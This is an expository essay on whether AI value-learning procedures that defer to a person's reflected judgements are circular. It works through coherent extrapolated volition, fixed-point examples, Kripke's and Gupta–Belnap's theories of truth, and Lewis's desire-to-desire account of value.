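# Circularity in procedures that work out what a person would value on reflection

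## What the procedures do and why they are called circular

Some proposals for aligning artificial intelligence (AI) with human interests specify a process for finding the system's goal rather than stating the goal outright. The system works out what a person, or humanity as a whole, would approve of after learning more and thinking for longer, then acts on the answer. Such proposals belong to value learning, the broader effort to have an AI system find out what people value instead of giving it a written list of goals. In some, AI systems also help people reflect.

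Critics call these procedures circular because they use the person's judgements to settle what the person should judge. Critics make the same objection to reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy with the same structure, in which someone adjusts their judgements and principles to each other until they fit. "Circular" can mean several different things, and how serious the objection is depends on where in the procedure the circularity occurs.

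### Why not take people at their word?

The obvious alternative is to write the goals down. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test this with an imaginary being they call the Golem Genie, which can reshape the universe and takes every instruction literally. In fifty years it will return to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce everywhere, permanently. If it were told to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the same blissful experience. A machine with similar powers and the goal of minimising human suffering would probably find a painless way to kill everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm offer this as an intuition pump. It gives good reason to think that no existing moral theory is safe to hand over, but it doesn't show whether somebody could write a better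 one.

Telling the machine to satisfy people's current desires works little better. One person's preferences often contradict each other, so no possible world satisfies them all, and different people's preferences conflict too. It might therefore be easier for a powerful optimiser to change people's desires than to satisfy them, for example by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues that preferences, as rankings of outcomes, leave out most of what people mean when they call an act cruel or a friend loyal, and that a single utility scale ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure.

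People also make ordinary mistakes. Two cases from the literature on idealised values show quite different kinds.

Suppose Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no inner life. If Alfred knew this, he would stop wanting to make it happy. An AI that served his stated wish would work towards something impossible, because the robot cannot be happy. Asking what Alfred would want if he knew the facts gives a better answer, and hardly anyone would object to asking that.

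Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she did not have it. She already knows what she wants and that she dislikes wanting it, so no missing fact explains her trouble. Anyone who says that her real values exclude the co-worker's suffering is ranking her wish about her desires above the desire itself, although both are hers. Most people would do so without hesitation, and they may well be right, but the ranking requires a judgement about how to improve Harriet, and that judgement has to come from somewhere. The charge of circularity is therefore much stronger in Harriet's case than in Alfred's, where it has little force.

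### Goals that point to a process

An idealisation procedure is a real or hypothetical process that turns a person's present attitudes into those they would have under better conditions. Proposals differ on which conditions count as better, and examples include full information, a more vivid imagination, greater calm, more consistency, and long argument with other people.

Idealising subjectivism is the view that something is valuable for a person because they would value it after an idealisation procedure. On this view, these idealised attitudes make the thing valuable, so there is nothing further for them to match. An idealising subjectivist therefore cannot judge a procedure in the usual way, by how often it gets the right answer. Someone who thinks that value exists independently of anybody's attitudes can also recommend reflection, but as a way to discover what is valuable, and can at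 least in principle ask whether it succeeds.

The corresponding idea in AI design is indirect normativity, which means specifying an AI's goal by describing a process that would determine it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. *Indirect decision theory* supposes that a utility function describes its author's preferences, but doubts that the function has any simple specification, and the author certainly does not know it. The post therefore defines the utility of a possible world as how good the author would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection". A powerful AI should then choose the action with the highest expected utility on that definition. A designer does not have to be an idealising subjectivist to use this approach. They might believe in independent moral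 truths and think that reflection is the likeliest way to reach them, or they might have no view about the nature of value and simply distrust every written list.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is an early and detailed proposal of this type. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. So far Fred is in the same position as Alfred. Yudkowsky then asks him a harder question, which is what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Before he could answer, he would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky grants that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs.

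Yudkowsky's definition, which he calls poetic, sets the AI's target as what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI is to act where these extrapolated wishes converge and support one another. Where they diverge or conflict, it should leave the matter undecided or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess. The definition ends with the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted".

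That clause makes the procedure refer to itself. Yudkowsky again uses Fred to explain the part about extrapolation, saying that Fred's volition should take into account only the desires Fred would want it to. The system therefore has to settle whether Fred wants a desire included before it works out what sort of AI his volition favours. It would presumably exclude Harriet's sadism at that earlier step. The part about interpretation allows the whole process to rewrite or replace itself, if that is what people would want. Even the phrase about being more the people we wished we were is partly self-referential, since it lets the present person's wishes shape the person whose wishes will count.

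Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," so the programmers must supply a first version good enough to find out which version humanity would prefer. He allows that different adequate first versions might settle into different stable final ones. The text describes work in progress, and he calls it obsolete within its own pages, so it is safer to read it for the structure it describes than as a finished design.

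### A schema and an example

The same notation describes all these proposals. Let p be a person as they are now, and R a process of reflection. Then R(p) is the person after reflection, and J(R(p), x) is that person's verdict on an option x, which might be an action, a policy or a possible world. The AI takes this verdict as its target. For Alfred, R supplies a single fact, x is an afternoon spent entertaining the robot, and his verdict changes from favourable to indifferent. *Indirect decision theory* uses the same formula, with a possible world as x. In CEV, p is all of humanity, and p's wishes help determine R.

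Now suppose that Ruth asks an AI adviser how much weight she should give to privacy against convenience. The adviser asks whether she would share her location with her family, let a shop keep a record of what she buys, or let an insurer see how she drives in return for a discount. She says yes to the first, yes to the second after some hesitation, and no to the third. The adviser then writes a summary of her views, in which she minds being watched mainly when somebody could use the information against her and is otherwise glad to save time. Ruth reads the summary, thinks it is well put, and answers the questions again. This time she says yes to the shop without hesitating and is less sure about refusing the insurer. The adviser stores the second set of answers as her considered view and will use it to choose hundreds of small settings for her.

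Here p is Ruth before the session, R is the questions, the summary and the second round together, R(p) is Ruth afterwards, and x is any one of the settings. Nothing underhand has happened, and people often do the same with friends. Ruth may now see more clearly what she thought all along, or she may have picked up a tidy formula that somebody else wrote, and her second answers would look the same in either case.

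This arrangement can be circular in four places. One is the meaning of the verdict. If "good for Ruth" means only "what Ruth would judge good after R", it is unclear what she is asking when, after R, she asks whether a setting is good for her. Another is the choice of R. Somebody decided that a summary should come before the second round, and if Ruth should have made that decision, it matters whether that means Ruth before the session or Ruth after it.

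The loop also appears in a second place, her reason to trust R. She may well approve of the session once it is over, but she would be relying on the judgement that the session gave her. Asking the earlier Ruth instead works only while she can still understand the result. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the present person, who at long distance finds it "blankly incomprehensible". The last place is the adviser's effect on p, since the summary helps cause the answers that the adviser then records as evidence of what Ruth values. An argument that removes the loop at one of these places may not remove it at the others.

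### The complaint in its critics' words

The forum post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* states the circularity complaint directly. It describes a person seeking reflective equilibrium in their morality, who moves between general principles and particular judgements, clears up inconsistencies, and stops when they no longer feel any urge to change anything. At that point, the post says, "the morality judges itself". The person started from their initial intuitions, which one hopes steered the process somewhere good, but "the definition of the end result does not include your initial moral intuitions". The post makes the same point about CEV. A nasty CEV would also be coherent and have no wish to extrapolate further, and an observer could learn nothing else about it from its stability.

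If q is the reflected person R(p), the procedure stops when another round of reflection changes nothing, so that R(q) = q. The starting person p does not appear in this test. Ruth's session would pass it as soon as her answers and the adviser's summary agreed, even if the summary had persuaded her to change her answers.

The post also argues that mistakes tend to end the process too early, because the process stops at any state in which the person no longer wants to change, even one reached by mistake. For example, a person who cares about both preserving human cultures and individual freedom may find it hard to balance the two. Dropping one makes everything easier, and the dropped value is unlikely to return. Ruth might lose a dislike of being watched that she has never managed to put into words. If the summary leaves it out, the summary and her answers will fit together better without it.

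This argument shows that reaching a stable view is poor evidence that the view is good, but not that reflection usually ends badly. It also depends on the claim, asserted with little support, that such processes have many possible stopping points rather than one or a small group. If nearly every reasonable way of reflecting led Ruth to the same view of privacy, a test based only on her final view would do her little harm.

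Several readers disputed the post. One suggested that stopping at consistency was a prediction about what people will do, not a rule telling them to do it. Another wanted to leave out moral philosophy and have the machine follow an accurate model of how people evaluate things. Someone replied that such a model must also be right about what people would think in situations that have never come up, which begins to look like moral philosophy again. A third reader proposed forbidding any step that makes a person's morality simpler, so that values could not be lost unnoticed. But another pointed out that a person who stops applying different moral rules to different races has made their morality simpler and, many would say, more consistent.

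People who favour these procedures have also seen the difficulty. *Implementing our considered judgment*, whose author is broadly optimistic about the approach, describes a person who answers a question over a few days with the help of an oracle that reports their own considered judgement on any other question. The author concedes that the scheme could settle on a "virus", an answer that leads whoever reads it to give that same answer to every question. Such an answer would be perfectly stable but worthless. The author thinks this extreme outcome is unlikely and expects close scrutiny of each step to catch milder versions. But that scrutiny is also the person's own reasoning, and it has to be reliable enough to remove more errors than it adds.

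Yudkowsky had described another form of the problem in 2004. CEV is supposed to predict whether the present threatens anything that people will later value. But its output would be one of the main influences on the future, including on what people come to value, so the calculation has its own result among its inputs. Yudkowsky wrote that he was still pondering what order to evaluate things in to avoid "an infinite recursion". The concern in the forum post was that reflection stops too easily, whereas this calculation might never finish.

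## Four different things that circularity can mean

The four complaints of circularity in Ruth's session are about the meaning of a word, the choice of a method, the worth of an argument, and a chain of causes.

### The charges written out

A definition is circular if the term it defines also appears in the words that explain it. Suppose the adviser's makers write that x is good for Ruth if and only if R(p), the reflected Ruth, judges x to be good for Ruth. The phrase "good for Ruth" appears on both sides, so nobody could learn its meaning from the definition. If the makers had instead written "R(p) would choose x" on the right-hand side, the phrase would have appeared only once and the definition would not have been circular in this sense. Philosophers who explain value by people's dispositions to judge have tried several such rewordings.

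The regress charge is about who chooses R, the way of reflecting. Let C(q) be the way of reflecting that a person q would choose. If Ruth should choose her own way of reflecting, and the choice that counts is the one her reflected self, R(p), would make, then R = C(R(p)). Nobody can work out the right-hand side without already having R. Using an earlier procedure to choose R only moves the problem back, because somebody then has to choose that procedure.

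Circular justification is a fault in an argument. An example is the argument that the session is reliable because Ruth judges it reliable afterwards, and her judgements after the session are reliable. This argument is valid and its conclusion may well be true, but anyone who doubts the session has the same reason to doubt Ruth's judgements after it. A self-ratifying procedure is one that a person would approve of after going through it. If the charge of circular justification is right, that approval adds little or nothing to the case for the procedure.

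Feedback is the causal influence of an AI's output on the human judgements it later takes as input. Let h₁ be Ruth's judgements in the first round and a₁ the summary that the adviser writes from them. Her judgements in the second round, h₂, depend on both h₁ and a₁. When the adviser takes h₂ as input, it is using evidence that it helped to produce. This is not logically circular, because every influence runs forward in time. Research on performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the thing it forecasts, addresses a closely related problem.

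Ruth's session can have all four faults at once, which makes them easy to mistake for a single problem. With small changes to the story, some of the faults can occur without the others.

Suppose the adviser never speaks to Ruth and uses her old letters to predict what she would judge good for her after a week's thought. The makers chose a week in advance, for reasons of cost, and nobody claims that Ruth's later approval would show a week to be the right length. If "good for her" is also defined as whatever she would judge good for her after that week, the definition is circular, but that is the only kind of circularity left.

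Suppose the makers now replace "judge good for her" with "choose", but instruct the adviser to use whichever way of reflecting Ruth would pick after reflecting in that way. The adviser still works from the file and shows her nothing, and nobody has yet defended any way of reflecting, so only the regress remains.

A justification can be circular even when no AI has influenced the person giving it. Every Sunday for years, Ruth has written in a notebook until her mind was clear. When a friend asks why she trusts the habit, she answers that one of the views she reached by writing in the notebook is that doing so is a good way to reach views. Her answer doesn't define a term or lead her to a new method, but it relies on the habit it is meant to justify, so it would not persuade a friend who thought the notebook was misleading her.

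An adviser that only predicts which of two buttons Ruth will press on a privacy notice can still produce feedback if it puts the button it expects her to press at the top. If Ruth tends to press whichever button is at the top, the adviser's predictions will look better every week. The other three kinds of circularity are absent, because pressing a button is not an evaluative notion, the method never changes, and no one is making an argument.

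So rewording the definition does not change the order of the buttons. Hiding the adviser's output from Ruth stops the feedback, but someone still has to choose the method of reflection.

### Equations with the answer on both sides

All four loops lead to an equation of the form x = f(x), in which x depends on itself. In a circular definition, x is the set of things to which the term applies. In the regress, it is a way of reflecting. In the argument from approval, it is how far to trust the session. In feedback, it is a state of Ruth's judgements that another round would leave unchanged. The equation describes only where feedback would settle, and the process that leads there is ordinary cause and effect.

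A solution to the equation x = f(x) is a fixed point, a value that the process f returns unchanged. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003), which builds on the mathematician F. William Lawvere's work, derives many self-referential paradoxes and fixed-point theorems from one simple scheme. Whether the equation is harmless depends on f, as simple arithmetic can show.

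Let x be the weight that Ruth puts on privacy, from 0 to 1, and 1 − x the weight she puts on convenience. One round of questions, summary and questions turns x into f(x), and the next round starts from f(x). The functions below are invented to show what can happen.

If f(x) = 0.5x + 0.2, the equation x = f(x) has its unknown on both sides but still has exactly one solution. Subtracting 0.5x from both sides gives 0.5x = 0.2, so the only fixed point is 0.4. Each round halves Ruth's distance from 0.4, so she approaches it wherever she starts.

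With f(x) = x, every value is a fixed point. Whether Ruth starts at 0.3 or 0.8, she stays there. She would pass a test of stability in both cases, so passing gives her no information.

An equation can also have no solution. An adviser told to answer yes if and only if its answer is no can't comply, because each answer requires the other. The failure depends partly on allowing only two answers. If Ruth may give any weight from 0 to 1, the matching rule f(x) = 1 − x has a solution at 0.5. Every continuous function from this range to itself has at least one fixed point, because its graph must meet the line y = x somewhere. But repeated rounds may not reach a fixed point. Starting from 0.9, Ruth's weight alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 forever under this rule.

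The function f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. The table compares it with 0.5x + 0.2 over six rounds.

| Round | 0.5x + 0.2, from 0.9 | 0.5x + 0.2, from 0.1 | 3x² − 2x³, from 0.6 | 3x² − 2x³, from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.250 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.325 | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.463 | 0.363 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 0.381 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
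| 5 | 0.416 | 0.391 | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.408 | 0.395 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Under the cubic rule, a start of 0.6 leads towards caring only about privacy, and a start of 0.4 leads towards not caring about it at all. Values near the middle fixed point, 0.5, move away from it because each round multiplies their distance from it by about 1.5. Two versions of Ruth who started at 0.501 and 0.499 would be at about 0.63 and 0.37 after twelve rounds. They would finish at opposite ends, and each could honestly report that her view had settled.

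Circularity can mean path dependence, where the result of reflection depends on the order of the steps or on small differences at the start. The order can matter even when the starting point does not. Suppose an argument for privacy moves Ruth halfway from her current position to 1, and an argument for convenience moves her halfway to 0. If she starts at 0.4, hearing the privacy argument first takes her to 0.7 and then to 0.35, while hearing the convenience argument first takes her to 0.2 and then to 0.6. If she keeps hearing the pair in the same order, her position after each pair approaches one third when privacy comes first and two thirds when convenience comes first, wherever she started, so whoever orders the arguments decides the result.

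### When there is exactly one answer

A condition called contraction rules out dependence on the start. A function f is a contraction if there is a number k below 1 such that, for every pair of starting points x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k|x − y|.

The function f is a contraction if one round shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a fixed proportion. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated rounds converge to it from any starting point. The theorem also requires that f always produce a value within the range of possible values and that this range have no gaps.

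The function f cannot have two fixed points, because it would leave the distance between them unchanged, and the condition requires that distance to shrink. It must have one, because each step is at most k times as long as the step before, so the values approach a limit. The function 0.5x + 0.2 meets the condition with k = 0.5. The cubic fails it, since 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.2 apart before the first round and 0.296 apart after it. Some functions that fail the condition still settle on a single fixed point from every starting value.

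Nobody knows whether human reflection is a contraction, and it isn't obvious how anyone could find out. A process can be a contraction on one measure of distance and not on another. The distance between two weights on privacy can be found by subtraction, but Ruth's whole outlook also includes loyalties, half-formed dislikes and ideas about fairness, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two such outlooks.

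The condition would be hard to test even with an agreed measure. It covers every pair of starting points for the same process, and Ruth cannot go back and start her session again with different views. Researchers could put many people through the same session, but even if their views moved closer on average, some pairs might have moved apart, and one such pair breaks the condition. The theorem also assumes that f is the same in every round, but Ruth may respond differently to the same summary when she is tired or has just learned a new concept.

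There is also some reason to expect reflection to fail the condition in places. People judge a new argument partly by what they already believe, so someone who cares a lot about privacy may find the next argument for it more convincing than someone who cares little, which is the pattern of the cubic. The forum post on friendly AI problems describes a value that drops out of a person's morality and never returns, much as a weight that reaches 0 under the same rule stays there.

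On other questions, reflection probably does contract. Two people who disagree about whether Alfred's puppy has feelings will probably come to the same view in one step if they both learn that it is a robot. Reflection might converge on questions of fact and split on questions like Ruth's, so it would be a mistake to ask whether it converges as a whole.

A proof of contraction shows that the process leads to one answer, but that is worth having only together with a reason to favour the process. The fixed point of 0.5x + 0.2 is 0.2 divided by 0.5, and Ruth's starting weight does not appear in that calculation. If the 0.2 represents the pull of the adviser's summary, then a differently worded summary with a pull of 0.45 would bring her to 0.9 just as reliably, whatever weight she started from. Her original view therefore has no effect on the final result. It may have an effect if the process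 does not converge, but such a process may instead preserve only her mood on the day she began.

### Kripke's grounded sentences

Weights can be numbers, but a definition settles whether a term applies or not. Logicians have studied loops of this second kind mainly through the word "true". The liar is the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true then it is not true, and if it is not true then it is true, so it has no solution, like the yes-or-no instruction. The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true". It is consistent whether we assume it is true or false, so it has too many solutions, as f(x) = x does.

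The logician Alfred Tarski's remedy was to divide language into levels, each with its own word for "true" that applies only to sentences at lower levels, so nobody can form the liar sentence. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, objected that this also rules out harmless talk. Suppose Dean says that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each means to include the other's remark, but no assignment of levels allows both to do so. Yet if Dean has said anything else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's remark is false. Dean's remark is then true if everything else Nixon said about Watergate was false, and false otherwise.

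Kripke's own construction uses a single word "true" and extends its use in stages. At the start, nobody applies the word to anything or denies it of anything. A learner can still see that snow is white, so at the next stage they call the sentence "Snow is white" true. After that they can do the same for "'Snow is white' is true", and so on. An "or" sentence becomes true as soon as one of its halves does, even if the other half is never called true or false.

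Later stages add verdicts and never withdraw any. Because the sentences form a set, the additions must stop, possibly after infinitely many stages. The process has then reached the smallest fixed point, where a further stage changes nothing. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value at this fixed point. Informally, tracing what a grounded sentence depends on, and what those sentences depend on in turn, eventually leads to sentences that do not mention truth.

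The liar and the truth-teller are both ungrounded, but Kripke distinguishes them. One can start the construction by arbitrarily declaring the truth-teller true or false and reach a larger fixed point without contradiction. The liar has no truth value in any fixed point, which is how Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence.

Whether a sentence is grounded usually depends on facts about the world. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Ordinarily one could check this by counting. But suppose this is the only thing Jones has said about Watergate, and Nixon has said that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, both remarks are paradoxical, even if neither man realizes it. Kripke concludes that examining the wording or meaning of sentences cannot show which ones are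 paradoxical.

The same holds for instructions about values. Ruth tells her adviser to copy her brother Sam's setting wherever she hasn't made a choice, and Sam tells his adviser to copy hers. If either of them has made a choice about location sharing, that choice decides the matter for both. If neither has, "on" for both and "off" for both fit the instructions equally well, as with the truth-teller. If Sam had instead asked for the opposite of Ruth's setting, and neither had chosen, no pair of settings would fit. Ruth's instruction is worded the same way in all three cases, so nobody could find the problem just by reading it.

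The same test applies to CEV's clause about extrapolating people as they wish to be extrapolated. If people had wishes only about how to treat their wishes, there would be nothing to start the extrapolation from. But they also have wishes about food, their children and being left alone, so a good part of the procedure may well be grounded.

Kripke's construction is certain to finish because its verdicts are permanent, a property he calls crucial to all his constructions. The comparison with reflection is limited because people often withdraw their verdicts as they reflect. Ruth, for example, began by refusing the insurer and ended less sure.

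### Revision theory

A rival account allows verdicts to change. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta proposed it independently, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap extended it to circular definitions in general in a 1993 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) describes a procedure that starts with a complete guess about which sentences are true, works out what would be true if the guess were right, and repeats with the result as the new guess.

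The liar then changes from true to false and back at every step, while the truth-teller keeps whatever value it had in the first guess. Other loops settle on stable values. Let A be the sentence "B is true or C is true", B the sentence "A is true", and C the sentence "A is not true". Whatever the first guess about A, the next guess makes exactly one of B and C true, so the guess after that makes A true. One step later B is true and C is not, and the values stay that way. They don't depend on the first guess, much as Ruth's final weight doesn't depend on her starting weight under 0.5x + 0.2. On most versions of an approach like Kripke's, none of the three sentences ever gets a value.

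According to a theorem in the same entry, the three-sentence loop has one consistent assignment of truth and falsity, the truth-teller has two and the liar has none.

Gupta and Belnap apply the method to any definition in which the defined term recurs. Some of these are circular only in appearance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions gives an example with the numbers 0 and 1, which can be adapted to two of Ruth's settings. In the adapted version, the shop setting is acceptable if and only if at least one of the two settings is acceptable, and the insurer setting is acceptable if and only if neither is. The insurer setting cannot be acceptable, because then neither setting would be. But if the shop setting were also unacceptable, the definition would make the insurer setting acceptable, so the shop setting must be acceptable. The definition has the same effect as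 "only the shop setting is acceptable", in which the defined term does not recur.

Another definition in that entry can't be rewritten to remove its circularity. A thing is G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and Plato is G, or if it is Aristotle and Aristotle is not G. If we first guess that everything is G, the next guess contains Socrates and Plato, the one after adds Aristotle, and the guesses keep alternating between these two. If we first guess that only Xenocrates is G, the guesses alternate between Socrates with Aristotle and Socrates alone. After the first step, Socrates is always in and Xenocrates is always out. Plato stays in or out depending on the starting guess, like the truth-teller, and Aristotle never settles, like the liar.

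A circular definition can therefore be clear about most things and fail on a few. For "good for Ruth", it matters which settings the circle affects. Perhaps sharing her location with her family comes out as good whatever her starting guess, while the shop's record of her purchases comes out as good only if she started by assuming it was.

According to *Truth and Circular Definitions*, Orilia and Varzi's review of Gupta and Belnap's book, the book's basic thesis is that many central concepts are inherently circular. Critics can reply that every concept must sharply separate the things it covers from the things it doesn't, and that a concept like G cannot do this. But "bald" can't do it either, and hardly anyone thinks it is meaningless.

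Revision theory also prevents a bad circular definition from affecting unrelated matters. Even if we define a thing as G if and only if it is not G, we cannot prove anything new about matters that do not involve G. A logician can therefore report that a case is unstable and move on, but the adviser still has to leave the switch on or off.

The procedure could have a special rule for unsettled cases, as CEV does when it leaves a matter undecided. Such rules can bring the paradox back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) describes this "revenge problem" for Kripke's theory, which treats the liar sentence as undefined, neither true nor false. The sentence "This sentence is either false or undefined" is true if it is undefined, so calling it undefined does not resolve the paradox. The same problem would arise if Ruth approved of a setting exactly when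 her reflection had either rejected it or left it open. This case is unlikely, but it shows that adding a third verdict does not always remove the paradox.

Revision theory looks more like reflection than Kripke's construction does, since people start with opinions and change them. But Gupta and Belnap treat each revised guess as at least as good as the one before it. This is reasonable for a definition, because only the definition determines how to use the term. Reflection can't rely on the same assumption, because Ruth and her critics disagree about whether her second set of answers is at least as good as her first.

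### What decides whether a loop does harm

Self-reference alone is not a contradiction. "This sentence contains four words" refers to itself and is simply false. Kripke adds that self-referential sentences are as legitimate as arithmetic itself, because Kurt Gödel constructed them inside arithmetic.

Avoiding loops doesn't guarantee avoiding paradox either. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined an endless line of sentences, each of which is "All the later sentences are untrue". Suppose one of them is true. Then all the later ones are untrue, including the next. But the next can be untrue only if some sentence after it is true, which contradicts the supposition. So none of them is true. But then all the sentences after the first are untrue, which makes the first one true. Yablo holds that no sentence in the line refers back to itself, though some philosophers dispute this.

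Having a further procedure choose R, another choose that one, and so on without end would avoid the loop R = C(R(p)), but it would give Ruth nowhere to begin. Such a chain need not be paradoxical, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-reference, a hierarchy of levels blocks paradoxes like Yablo's only if it has a lowest level.

Keeping the loop and looking for a way of reflecting that a person would choose again after using it is also risky. Suppose Ruth could reflect alone, with a friend, or with the adviser. After time alone she would recommend a friend, after talking to a friend she would recommend time alone, and after a session with the adviser she would recommend the adviser. The adviser is the equation's only solution because it is the only option that leaves her wanting more of it. Counting the solutions doesn't show why a method is stable,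 which is what matters here.

The argument from Ruth's approval is like the truth-teller because it is consistent whether or not we suppose that the session is reliable. Her approval of the session could be correct, or it could be one more unreliable product of an unreliable session. More rounds cannot show which is the case. Evidence from outside the session might, for instance if old friends who have never used the adviser read her final answers and recognise her in them.

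With feedback, the process may always settle on the same answer, and the harm depends on how much the adviser shaped that answer. The adviser's influence is easier to investigate than the other loops. Researchers could give different summaries to people with similar initial views and measure how much their final answers differ. A wide spread would mean that the stored answers depend heavily on who wrote the summary.

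## Defining the good as what would be judged good

The makers of Ruth's adviser wrote that x is good for her if and only if she would judge it good for her after reflection. This is a dispositional theory of value, which explains what is valuable by what people would favour under suitable conditions. The usual comparison is with colour. Many philosophers hold that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal light. Most people find that sentence harmless even though the word "red" appears in it twice.

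*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), a symposium of three linked papers, describes dispositional theories as analysing value through a disposition to take some favourable attitude. The analysis becomes circular when that attitude is the judgement that the thing is good.

### The argument in steps

1. "X is good" means "people would judge X good under ideal conditions".
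2. To judge X good is to believe that X is good.
3. So "X is good" means "people would believe, under ideal conditions, that X is good".

The last line still contains the word that the definition was meant to explain. If G(x) means "x is good" and B(…) means "people would believe, under ideal conditions, that …", the definition is G(x) = B(G(x)). Replacing the G on the right with its definition gives B(B(G(x))), and doing so again gives B(B(B(G(x)))). Each substitution adds another B but leaves a G in the middle. Defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" avoids this problem because a single substitution removes the word "bachelor".

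Step 2 is hard to give up. Smith and colleagues point out that moral judgements resemble beliefs: people deny them, use them in "if" clauses, and can have better or worse reasons for them. Some philosophers still hold that calling a thing good only expresses approval of it. This view avoids the circularity, but its defenders must explain why approval resembles belief so closely.

The argument also depends on the word "means" in step 1. Someone who believes in independent moral truths can accept that a thing is good if and only if fully informed people would believe it good, because they think such people would reliably recognise those truths. Idealising subjectivists can't give this explanation, because they don't think there are independent moral truths to recognise.

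### A fully informed person asks about pleasure

A toy case from the literature on idealised values shows how this circularity can stall a person's deliberation. Suppose a thing is good if and only if you would believe it good with full information. Ruth has full information and asks whether pleasure is good. On this theory, she is asking whether she would believe pleasure good if she had full information. Since she already has it, she is asking whether she believes pleasure is good. But she asked because she hasn't made up her mind, and to do so she would like to know whether pleasure is good, which is the question she started with.

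The same circularity arises for action. Suppose that what Ruth should do is whatever she would do with full information. She has the information, so she tries to work out what she would do. But she is conscientious, so she would try to do what she should, and that is what she is trying to work out.

She can still escape the circle by simply forming a belief. On this theory, she is right if she comes to believe that pleasure is good, and also right if she comes to believe that it isn't. She can choose an action in the same way. Either answer would confirm itself, as with the truth-teller sentence, so the theory gives her no reason to prefer one. More inquiry won't help because, by hypothesis, she has nothing left to find out, and nothing guarantees that having all the facts would make one answer stand out.

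An idealising subjectivist can reply that we should expect this. If value does not exist independently of people's attitudes, then at some point the facts no longer settle Ruth's question and she has to settle it herself. Her last step would create a standard for her rather than match an existing one. Even calling that step infallible would be odd, like calling somebody's taste in food infallible. I think this reply is coherent, but it concedes that Ruth finally has to decide a question that the theory presented as having an answer for her to find.

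The case also depends on Ruth using the theory while she deliberates. She may never have heard of it, and may instead reach a view by thinking about particular pleasures and noticing that she dislikes the malicious ones. The theory then applies to a belief she formed without it.

Before the last step, the definition is often useful, because it sends people like Alfred off to learn something.

### Lewis's desire to desire

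Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his contribution to the 1989 symposium, starts from the idea that values are roughly what we are disposed to value. A full theory must explain what valuing is, which sorts of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. The first question is the one that bears on circularity. Lewis says that to value something is to desire to desire it, and he refuses to explain valuing as judging or believing a thing to be valuable.

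Let D(x) be "we would desire to desire x under ideal conditions". Lewis defines G(x) as D(x), and G does not appear in D(x), so no further substitution is needed. Ruth's present judgement that x is good can still be a belief that D(x), which can be false because people often mispredict what they would want. Lewis can therefore keep step 2 of the argument, since the attitude that makes something a value is now the desire to desire it rather than the judgement that it is a value.

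Harriet does not want to have her sadistic desire. If that remains true under ideal conditions, and only her attitudes count, her co-worker's failure is not a value on this account. A fully informed Ruth is also better placed than before, because desires often arise without anyone deciding to have them, and she can notice whether she wants to want pleasure. She may be torn, in which case the definition gives no clear answer, but that is a different problem from circularity.

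The repair works only if desiring something does not involve thinking it good. Otherwise the definition is circular again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* raises this difficulty for a related family of theories, which explain a thing's value by the attitudes it is fitting to have toward it. Ordinary cravings suggest that desire need not involve thinking something good, since a smoker can want a cigarette without thinking it good. Desires about desires are a harder case, because someone who wants to want to go running will probably explain this by saying that running is good for them.

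Lewis can answer that the opinion causes the desire without being part of it, which is enough to save the definition. But this may not help Ruth. If her desires about desires depend on her opinion of what is good, and she forms that opinion by consulting those same desires about desires, she is stuck again, even though the definition is not faulty.

Bribes and threats cause another problem. Suppose a demon will torture Ruth unless she wants a saucer of mud for its own sake. She would then very much want to want the mud, but it would still be worthless. A defender of Lewis could count only the desires to desire that a person has for their own sake, which would exclude Ruth's because she has it only to avoid torture. That seems to deal with the demon without reintroducing "good" into the definition.

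An older objection comes from G. E. Moore, who in 1903 considered the suggestion that "good" means "what we desire to desire". He replied that one can sensibly wonder whether what we desire to desire is good, whereas nobody who understands the words can wonder whether bachelors are unmarried. Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* traces the suggestion to a paper that Bertrand Russell read to a secret society in 1897. Moore's argument requires that competent speakers can always see, on reflection, when two expressions mean the same. If that were so, no correct definition could tell a competent speaker anything new, which is hard to believe. Pigden thinks a weaker premise would revive the argument and concludes that the desire-to-desire theory is false, so Lewis's definition may be wrong even though it avoids the circle.

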